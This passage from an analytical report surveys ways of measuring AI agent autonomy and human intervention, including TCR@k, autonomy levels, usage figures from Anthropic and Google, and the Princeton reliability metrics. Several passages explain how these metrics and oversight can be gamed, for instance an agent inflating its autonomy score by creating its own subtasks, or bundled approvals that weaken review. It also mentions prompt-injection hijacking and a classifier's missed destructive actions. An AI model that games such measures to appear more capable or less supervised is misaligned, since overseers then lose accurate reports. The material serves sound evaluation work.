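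The same study calculates a handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more action. This helps distinguish quick corrections from cases where the user gives up on the agent and finishes the job by hand.

### Tasks completed with limited help

Human-in-the-loop load and TCR@k come from security research. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page and hijack an agent that reads it, so many agents ask a person to approve every consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, studied software that tracks which data an agent can trust and asks for approval only when an action might break a security policy. Earlier evaluations had shown how many more tasks agents fail with such software, and the researchers wanted to show how much human work it saves.

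In the example the load is 6, because the formula ignores the two interventions on the failed task. Ignoring failed tasks made sense for Kolluri and colleagues, because no people took part in their experiments. They counted the actions that failed the policy check and assumed that a person would have approved each one. That assumption is plausible when the agent succeeds, but in most failed runs the agent kept trying actions that the policy didn't allow, and a real user would have stopped it. A company with records of what people actually did doesn't need the assumption, and in the example the formula would leave out a quarter of its interventions.

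Load can also fall when an agent gets worse. If the agent had failed the task that took four interventions, its load would drop from 6 to 2. TCR@4 would correctly reflect the decline, falling from 90% to 80%. Load is also a total that grows with the number of tasks, so it can only be used to compare agents that attempted the same set.

TCR@k is more informative because k can vary. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes alone, while TCR with no limit on interventions is the ordinary success rate. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier papers compared the TCR@0 of secured agents with the unlimited rate of unsecured ones, which overstated how much security reduced task completion. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini model completed 24.3% of tasks alone when every consequential action needed approval. With Prudentia, the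 researchers' own system, it completed 59.1% alone.

Their results also show why load should be reported with a success rate. With the o4-mini model, Prudentia had a load of 19.2 and completed 73.2% of tasks, while an earlier system called FIDES had a load of 36.8 and completed 75.7%. Most of the reduction in load is probably real, since completing slightly fewer tasks is unlikely to nearly halve the load.

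Some of the saving comes from asking people a different question. If a user wants an agent to work through a ten-item to-do list that arrived by email, the old method requires the user to approve ten actions. Prudentia can instead ask once whether the email is trustworthy and then carry out all ten. This may well be better for the user, who has to read the email only once. But a developer could lower almost any intervention count the same way, by combining ten decisions into one approval. If the user approves without reading, oversight gets worse even though the count has fallen from ten to one.

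Bundling would also improve TCR@k, and a developer could report only the k that looks best. In the example, TCR@1, TCR@2 and TCR@3 are all 80%, so a developer would look better by advertising TCR@4. Publishing the rate for every k up to some limit prevents this selective reporting, but bundling would still improve the published rates.

*HAS-Bench* includes a rescue rate, which is the share of the tasks an agent fails alone that it completes once a person takes part. If the four tasks that involved help in the example would all have failed without it, the rescue rate is three out of four, or 75%. This rate can be misleading because it can fall when an agent improves. If the next version completes those three tasks alone, its only remaining failure is the task it also failed with help, so its rescue rate drops to 0% even though its TCR@0 rises from 60% to 90%.

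### Required approvals and requests for help

Some researchers count only the points where an agent cannot continue without a person. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, calls these points mandatory gates and divides their number by the number of consequential decisions. A decision is consequential if it changes, for example, the candidate molecule, the hypothesis, the plan or when to stop, but not if it only corrects a syntax error.

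Checking a procedure before laboratory equipment may run it counts as a gate. For this reason, Li and colleagues give AutoLabs, a system that writes such procedures, a lower autonomy level than systems that run experiments without a check. Gates do not include watching the agent, inspecting its work later, stopping it in an emergency or setting its limits at the start.

The 4% rate in the example counts only the two required approvals. It excludes the other six interventions, even if they prevented serious mistakes. The rate therefore reflects the design of the workflow more than the agent's performance. A company could lower it by letting the agent proceed when nobody answers an approval request within ten seconds, or by classifying more decisions as consequential.

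Li and colleagues pair the rate with a loop-completion rate, the share of runs in which the agent acts, learns from the result and adjusts without a mandatory gate. They also argue that an agent should be credited with a level of autonomy only if it reaches that level in a set share of runs within a stated field of work, so that one impressive demonstration counts for little.

The consultation rate counts tasks in which the agent itself asks for information, advice or approval. It is part of a framework for supply chains by Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*. They combine it with an initiative rate, the share of tasks that the agent created for itself instead of receiving from a user:

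Autonomy Score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The two weights add up to 1, and each organisation chooses its own. With equal weights, the agent in the example scores 0.30, because a person assigned all ten tasks and the agent asked for help with four. The agent can raise this score without doing any more work. If it writes itself one extra subtask for each assignment and needs no help with these, there are 20 tasks, the initiative rate rises to 50%, the consultation rate falls to 20%, and the score more than doubles to 0.65.

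This matters in practice because agents in the framework's only experiment could create tasks freely. Trumpler and colleagues ran 240 simulations of the beer game, a classic exercise in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another. Higher autonomy scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no statistically significant relationship for the other two. The score was therefore a poor guide to performance, as the researchers intended, because they regard autonomy as separate from ability. Their simulated user approved every request and gave no advice, so asking for help could never improve a decision, and the experiment cannot show when consultation is worthwhile.

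A consultation rate also leaves out interventions that the agent didn't request. If a user notices an agent ordering 500 crates instead of 50 and stops it, the rate doesn't change. An overconfident agent would look especially good because it rarely asks for help.

### Time and attention

Roboticists faced a similar problem more than twenty years ago and approached it by measuring time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect tolerance, which is how long a user can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. They combine this with interaction effort, roughly the time it takes to instruct the robot:

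Robot attention demand = interaction effort ÷ (interaction effort + neglect tolerance)

Attention demand is the share of a user's time that one robot takes up. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues give the example of an operator who spends five minutes entering a route that a robot then follows for an hour. The robot's attention demand is 5 ÷ (5 + 60), or about 8%. Dividing 1 by this figure gives 13, the number of robots that one person could in theory operate, which Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out. The real number would be lower, because the operator has to remember what each robot is doing and the effort per robot grows.

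Olsen and Goodrich also describe how neglect tolerance can mislead. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its user can ignore it for longer. For the same reason, a software agent that spends two hours on a ten-minute job will tend to have few interventions per hour. People who don't trust a robot step in sooner, so the same machine can appear less autonomous with one operator than with another.

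Steinfeld and colleagues count only unplanned interventions per unit of time, so a sudden correction would count but a scheduled approval would not. They also measure how long a robot waits for help, and split the delay into the time to deliver the request and the operator's time to notice it, to understand the situation and plan, and to act. An agent that asks a question at 6 p.m. and gets its answer at 9 a.m. needs only one intervention but waits 15 hours. AlShikh and colleagues' measure of speed would not include this delay, because it excludes time spent waiting for people.

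Most formulas also leave out the effort of watching the agent. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) proposes an Intervention Reduction Rate, which is the percentage fall in an overseer's total burden of watching and intervening. Suppose a supervisor spends 60 minutes watching an agent and 20 minutes correcting it. A new version that halves the corrections reduces the burden from 80 minutes to 70, or by 12.5%, whereas a count of corrections would fall by 50%. The rate compares two systems, so it can't describe a single agent. The paper's experiments used a rule-based program as the overseer, though human annotators who judged the cases blind agreed with its verdicts.

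Even a full record of a run can leave out work that people do before it starts and after it ends. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists building the apparatus, developing the procedure, curating the data and confirming the results by hand. A laboratory could truthfully report that its agent ran for 48 hours without help even if a chemist had spent a week preparing the run.

### The least help an agent needs

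All these measures take the amount of human help as they find it. An evaluator can instead control the help and find out how much the agent needs. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a test of this kind, based on five roles that a user can have. They illustrate the roles with an agent that has to research the economic impact of generative AI:

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
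|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user may keep the data analysis and can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for advice; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only for things such as a password or a decision on the report's format |
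| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

An assisted evaluation starts with a set of tasks and a required success rate. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches the required rate, it is an L5 agent. Otherwise it tries again with a user who approves or rejects actions, as at L4. If it still fails, the user starts giving advice, as at L3, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes. The user, who may be a person or another AI agent, keeps a log throughout. The evaluator then uses the log to decide which level fits the help the agent received.

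At a required rate of 60%, the agent in the ten-task example is L5. At 80%, it is L4 if the two tasks with one intervention needed only an approval, but L3 if they needed advice. Readers therefore cannot interpret a published level without knowing the required rate and the tasks.

Luck can also affect the rating, especially when there are few tasks. An agent that succeeds on 75% of tasks has about a 53% chance of completing at least eight out of ten in a round. It could easily fail the first round, pass the second by chance and be rated L4, even though the user's approvals made no difference. Repeating each round would reduce this risk but increase the cost, which is already high because an L1 agent needs five rounds. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest starting at the level the developer expects and moving up or down from there.

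The test partly measures ability, which is in tension with the three researchers' argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability. They argue that a very capable agent can still be built to consult its user before every action. But an agent designed to work without any user is L5 by design, and it will not pass as L5 in the test if it fails half its tasks. This may be an advantage for a buyer, since what the agent can do alone matters more than what its developer intended.

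Feng, McDonald and Zhang want independent bodies to use such tests to issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

Reading an agent's code takes far fewer resources. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its parts interact, how it involves people and how well people can observe it. For human involvement, they looked mainly at one AutoGen setting, which determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to finish, or never.

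Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement. Three raters agreed fairly well on this attribute, with a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much less about which actions an application could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools. Even a clear setting can be hard to interpret, since Dream Team, one of the seven, still has a sub-agent that requires a person.

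Reading an agent's code avoids the damage that running it might do, and can reveal a risky design before release. But the code shows only when an agent may ask for help, not how often it does. Of two agents with the same setting, one could need one intervention a week and the other fifty a day. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code alone misses how agents respond to users, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept code inspection only as a preliminary step for the same reason. In a public report, code inspection would work best as context for an intervention rate.

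### Choosing figures for a public report

TCR@k is the best headline figure for results on a fixed set of tasks. An outside body can define the tasks in advance, whereas the developer's software usually defines the steps. Failures lower TCR@k, so an agent can't improve its score by failing without an intervention. Most readers will also understand "eight out of ten tasks with at most one intervention" more easily than an index of 0.96.

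The report should give TCR@k for every k up to a fixed limit and include interventions on failed tasks. It should count an approval that covers ten actions as one intervention and record that it covered ten actions. It should also give the total human time, including time spent watching the agent, because TCR@1 treats a two-second click and a two-hour takeover the same.

In daily use, companies often don't know which tasks succeeded, so they can't calculate TCR@k reliably. Interventions per task, broken down into required approvals, answers, corrections and takeovers, would be a reasonable substitute. The report has to define a task as something a user assigned, because otherwise an agent could improve its rate by creating subtasks.

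The Autonomy Index is the least suitable formula for comparing companies because it depends heavily on how each one logs steps. A developer could still use it internally to compare two versions of the same agent, as long as the logging and tasks stay the same.

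## Interventions measured in use at Anthropic and Google

Companies that run agents already hold many of the records needed to count interventions. Anthropic and Google have each published a few figures from real use, but neither reports the Autonomy Index or TCR@k. Each company chose its own events to count and its own denominators, so their figures measure different things.

### What Anthropic could see

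Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from two sources, one of which is Claude Code. Because Anthropic runs Claude Code, it can link a user's requests into whole sessions and see when the agent worked, when it stopped to ask something and when the user stopped it. But Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

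The other source is the public API, the interface through which thousands of customers connect Claude to their own software. It covers many kinds of agents, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. The researchers therefore sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and judged each one separately, using the instructions and conversation that came with it. Anthropic doesn't see any checks that a customer's staff later make in their own software. Both sources cover only Claude, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently.

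Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading most of the records, so they used Claude to classify them. Claude rated the complexity of each task, classified whether a person was involved and grouped the reasons for stops. For sessions by Anthropic's own staff, it also assessed whether the task had succeeded, so Claude was evaluating work done by Claude. The researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

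### Fewer interventions per session

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions alone would be less encouraging, because people also intervene less when they stop checking its work.

The two trends may not describe the same work. The success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the number of interventions is an average per session, so much of the fall in interventions could have come from easier tasks. The starting success rate is also not given, and doubling from 10% to 20% would mean something very different from doubling from 40% to 80%.

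The main text also doesn't define an intervention. If approving an action counts as one, staff could have lowered the average number of interventions per session just by switching off approval requests. They could also have lowered it by working in shorter sessions, since spreading the same work over twice as many sessions would halve the average. Anthropic's staff are also unusual users. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them as some of the technology's earliest adopters.

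Later figures from inside Anthropic measure success and output. According to the website The State of AI, Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest internal engineering tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average. Readers cannot tell from either number how much help Claude needed, because engineers who correct an agent more often may also ship more code.

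Anthropic also measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of Claude Code users was doubling.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that task difficulty and working time are not directly comparable. The estimate is also weak support for leaving an agent unsupervised, because a user who needs the work to be right will supervise an agent that fails half the time on such tasks.

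### Why experienced users interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users can turn these requests off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

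Anthropic attributes this pattern to a change in how people supervise, although one might expect people who trust an agent more to interrupt it less. Suppose Claude is about to delete the wrong file as the twentieth action of a turn. A new user, who has approved the first 19 actions, refuses the twentieth. An experienced user, who has approved nothing, notices the mistake and stops the agent. Claude behaved the same way both times, but only the experienced user's turn counts towards the interruption rate. If approvals and refusals counted as interventions, the new user would have intervened 20 times and the experienced user once.

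The change in approval habits probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose the interruption rate depended only on whether a session was auto-approved, and all sessions had the same number of turns. Users would then have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approved sessions grew from 20% to 40% of the total. A gap that large is possible, but Anthropic mentions other likely causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and may have a better sense of when to step in. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would largely show how much of the increase came from the change in approval habits.

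Heavy users may also have preferred auto-approval from their first week, in which case part of the trend reflects who keeps using Claude Code rather than how people change. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published the study, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

A rising interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has got worse. Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, and the agent never changes. If experienced users' share of turns grows from 20% to 60%, the overall rate rises from 5.8% to 7.4%. An influx of new users lowers the rate. The user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a version released in those weeks could have seemed to need less supervision only because more of its users were beginners.

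Interruptions are also only a small part of users' corrections. A user who waits for Claude to finish before telling it that the answer is wrong hasn't interrupted it. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users pushed back about ten times as often as they interrupted.

### Reasons for stopping

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for the stop. The most common reasons were:

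| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
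| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of the interruptions had little to do with a mistake, because the user had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Another 17% happened because the agent was too slow or did too much, which are problems with the product even if the code was correct.

The largest group of interruptions is harder to interpret because it includes both users adding context they forgot to mention and users correcting the agent's mistakes. Only the corrections reflect agent errors, so a reliability measure based on interruptions would have to separate the two. The remaining 32% of interruptions had reasons other than the five in the table.

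Some of Claude's stops also depend on how the user has set it up. If the user grants access to a database in advance, Claude does not need to stop to ask for credentials, so it stops less often even though it is no more capable.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty. But it cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, could affect the result.

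### Human involvement on the API

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks take more steps. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, though Anthropic can't measure experience on the API.

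These percentages are upper bounds. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a record as having no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Many records contain a person's words even though nobody is steering the agent, such as when software checks a user's message against moderation rules. Since that is usually a simple task, the overcount may be larger for simple tasks, and part of the 20-point gap could come from Claude's classification errors.

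Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If a supervised coding agent makes 200 calls on one task, and ten unsupervised customer-service agents each handle one task with five calls, a person is involved in 200 of the 250 calls (80%) but only one of the 11 tasks (9%). Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, so the share of agents that people supervise could be far from 73%. Involvement is also broader than intervention, because a person may be able to stop an agent without ever doing so.

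### Google's code changes

Google's figure comes from a risk assessment. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines how far AI has automated AI research inside Google DeepMind, and finds that some components are becoming automated but people remain involved. Part of the evidence is that about 88% of code changes still needed a human. Dragan and Popa (2026) present Google's approach to safety for the new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

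Press accounts differ on what the human does. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes changes that need a person to steer or contribute. The Russian technology site iXBT describes them more narrowly, as changes that need a person's edits, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

The broader description seems right, judging by the numbers in iXBT's article. The share of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project) that DeepMind delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September 2026. That leaves 88.1%, so the 88% appears to be every pull request that staff did not fully delegate. It could include a change that an engineer wrote without any AI, one that an agent wrote after ten corrections, and one in which a person adjusted a single line.

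According to iXBT, a person checks every change before release, including the fully delegated ones, so the 88% is not the share of changes that a person looks at, either. If that check counts as an intervention, people intervene in 100% of the changes.

A high human share is compatible with DeepMind's statement that AI writes more than 75% of its production code. If an agent writes 90 of the 100 lines in every pull request and an engineer writes the other ten, AI has written 90% of the code, yet every change needed a person. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives a similar figure for Google as a whole, where developers review the generated code. Neither percentage can be converted into an intervention rate, because AI's share of the code doesn't measure how often a person stepped in.

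Google's 88% can't be compared with Anthropic's 3.3 interventions per session because Google counts each pull request that needed human help once, however much help the agent needed. If engineers completed ten pull requests, each in one session with an agent, and corrected the agent once in nine of them, Google's figure would be 90% and Anthropic's would be 0.9 interventions per session. If they corrected it ten times in each of those nine sessions, Google's figure would still be 90%, but Anthropic's would rise to 9.

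The 73% of tool calls is hard to compare with Google's 88% of pull requests, even though both are percentages of work that involved a person. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls to produce one pull request, and a single instruction from an engineer would be enough to include the whole request in Google's 88%. The API data also come from thousands of customers with many kinds of tasks, while Google's come from its own AI developers.

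Anthropic also had reason to show that Claude Code needs less help, since that makes it a better product, whereas Google had reason to show a large human share, which reassures readers who worry that AI will improve itself without control. These incentives may influence which numbers each company emphasises, though they don't make the numbers wrong. Google could accurately report the same DeepMind data as 59% growth in full delegation in five months or as a fall of only 4.4 percentage points in the share of changes needing a human. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often had no way to tell what the scores in Google's 217-page report meant.

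### What practitioners say they do

Most companies that use agents publish no such records, but some of their developers have described their practices to researchers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the interviews and from 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use.

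Sixty of these respondents answered a question about how far their agent goes alone. Of these, 68% said it carries out at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. (Elsewhere the paper gives the 68% as "fewer than 10", which would exclude agents that run for exactly ten steps.)

These are mostly limits that developers chose, so they don't show how often agents make mistakes. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. Another agent investigates software faults but can only write bug reports, so engineers review its work every time, even if it never makes a mistake.

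In two of the case studies, an AI judge scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the responses with low scores, plus a random sample of those with high scores. If the team raises the score needed to avoid review, experts review more responses and the intervention rate rises, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Human checking also replaces formal tests. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark, so they had no fixed set of tasks for calculating a figure such as TCR@k. In the survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation said they rely on people to check outputs. Pan and colleagues attribute this partly to how hard it is to verify real work. Developers can run tests on a coding agent's program, but those building an insurance agent may learn of an error only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

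The researchers' sample leans towards their own professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even if the sample were random, the 68% figure, with 60 answers, would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Developers may also have loosened their limits as models improved in 2026.

### Whether to require approval of every action

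Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. Its experienced users stop approving each step but still intervene, so such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic would prefer rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in when necessary.

There are good reasons to doubt that constant approval works. Simon Willison, an independent developer, wrote in August 2026 that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't lead to safe behaviour. *The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests. That rate doesn't show whether users approved requests out of habit, because they still refused about one in 14, and attentive users of a good agent would also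 approve most requests. Researchers would need to know how many of the harmful actions users refused.

Anthropic's study has a similar gap, since it measures how often users interrupted Claude but not how many damaging actions they missed. It therefore can't show whether someone who interrupts 9% of turns catches as many errors as someone who reads each request. Some users who auto-approve everything may be watching closely, while others may not be watching at all.

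The argument is also weaker outside software. Anthropic acknowledges that code is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often kept fixed points for human review because they had no quick way to verify the results.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, would avoid much of the friction. Interrupting an agent doesn't help once it has taken such an action. Claude estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on the API were irreversible, so the rule would affect about one call in 125, and Anthropic's objection to approving every action would barely apply. It would be difficult to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, especially when the software has no information about what happens after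 the call.

In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced after the study, a classifier checks each tool call for potentially destructive actions before it runs. Willison considers this better than constant approval, but notes that auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. Auto-approval figures from after its introduction are hard to compare with those from early 2026, because "no manual approval" can now mean that a classifier checks every action.

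Outsiders have little means of testing Anthropic's argument, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because an approval rule would slow down a product it sells. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Anthropic let external researchers submit questions about its usage data in 2026, but it kept the raw data, ran the analyses itself and reviewed every output. A regulator considering an approval rule would need to compare how many harmful actions got through in sessions with and without manual approval, for tasks of similar difficulty.

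## The Princeton reliability metrics and public tracker

Figures from daily use depend on who the users are and what work they give the agents. In a laboratory, researchers can give every agent the same tasks, repeat them and change one condition at a time. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this with agents built on 15 models. They scored the agents on twelve metrics and published the results on a website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The metrics could fill much of the evaluation section of an agent card, but none of them counts human interventions.

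### Four dimensions from safety engineering

The four dimensions are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and each has a precedent in older industries. Aviation regulators require flight-critical software to run the same way every time (consistency) and sensors to withstand extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration (robustness). Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, so that failures are at least predictable. Industrial safety standards set stricter limits on dangerous failures when the consequences would be worse.

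Engineers in these fields define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents. People disagree about what counts as a failure, users can give an agent almost any task, and the websites and software it works with keep changing. The twelve metrics are a working substitute. A company can use them to check whether one agent behaves more consistently than another, but not to predict how many failures to expect per 1,000 of its own tasks.

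In these metrics, safety means only how often an agent breaks rules during ordinary work and how much damage that could do. The metrics don't cover deliberate attacks, server outages or whether an agent's goals match its user's.

### How the tests work

The team used a 165-question version of GAIA, the set of assistant tasks that Starace used, and the airline tasks from τ-bench. In these, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team kept the remaining 26.

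According to the paper, each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the team set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. Any remaining differences between runs then came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. The team also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with faults in the tools and with changed data formats. They asked the agent after each task how confident it was, and used another model, GPT-4o, to search the records for broken rules.

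All twelve scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Action mix | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Action order | 1 − average of (edits needed to turn one run's action sequence into another's ÷ length of the longer sequence) |
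| Consistency | Resources | exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls ÷ the mean, averaged over these resources |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
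| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence (AUROC) |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with no broken rule ÷ all tasks |
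| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

### Consistency and pass^k

An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a task has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. One that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that always fails scores 1, because the formula is meant to measure repeatability separately from ability. In Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent succeeded in only 20.5% of attempts, yet its outcome consistency was 0.76 because it mostly failed the same tasks each time.

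A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If runs are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the agent instead always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, its average pass^8 is 90%. Some benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which would be almost 100% for the first agent with k = 8. An agent that always fails scores 0 on pass^k, so the measure suits a buyer who wants one number for dependable success. Outcome consistency is more useful to a developer trying to find out why an agent is unreliable.

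The June version of the paper corrects the outcome formula. The old formula divided the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, but its estimate of the variance was too high for this purpose. With four successes in five runs, the ratio was 0.20 ÷ 0.16 = 1.25, and 1 − 1.25 is negative, so the score became 0. Every task with mixed results scored 0 for the same reason. The corrected formula divides the observed variance, 0.16 in this example, by 0.25, the largest variance any pass-or-fail task can have. The score is then 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

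Before the correction, *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The averages in Princeton University's tracker now range from 0.55 to 0.87. The correction, newer models and repairs to the test software all contributed to the change.

Even the corrected scores can hide a lot of variation. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60. With five runs per task, this means it both succeeded and failed at least once on between 42% and 63% of the questions.

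Small differences in outcome consistency on τ-bench mean very little. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a score of 0.829, and its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.795. These scores fit three runs per task, not the five described in the paper. The models' accuracies, 79.5% and 60.3%, equal 62 and 47 successes out of 78 (26 tasks × 3), and 130 runs could not produce either percentage. With three runs, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 tasks and GPT-5.2 on 20, so the apparent improvement in consistency is a net difference of one task.

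Agents are more consistent in which actions they take than in the order they take them. An agent that searches, reads and writes in one run, but searches, writes and reads in the next, scores 1 for action mix and 0.33 for action order. On GAIA, the 15 agents score between 0.71 and 0.90 for mix and between 0.53 and 0.79 for order. Varying the order makes an agent's work harder to audit but can help it get around an obstacle, so Rabanser and colleagues allow users to leave out both the mix and order scores.

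Costs also vary. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean cost, and its 0.84 on τ-bench to about 17%. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

### Robustness

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests has a prompt robustness of 0.75. Because each robustness score is a ratio, an agent with low accuracy can still score highly.

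To test robustness to faults, the team's software disrupts 20% of an agent's calls, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate limits. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 on this test. But the test may be too easy, because in the code printed in the paper's appendix, the software retries a disrupted call up to three times before the agent receives an error. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so a fault reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls has about a 35% chance of encountering at least one fault.

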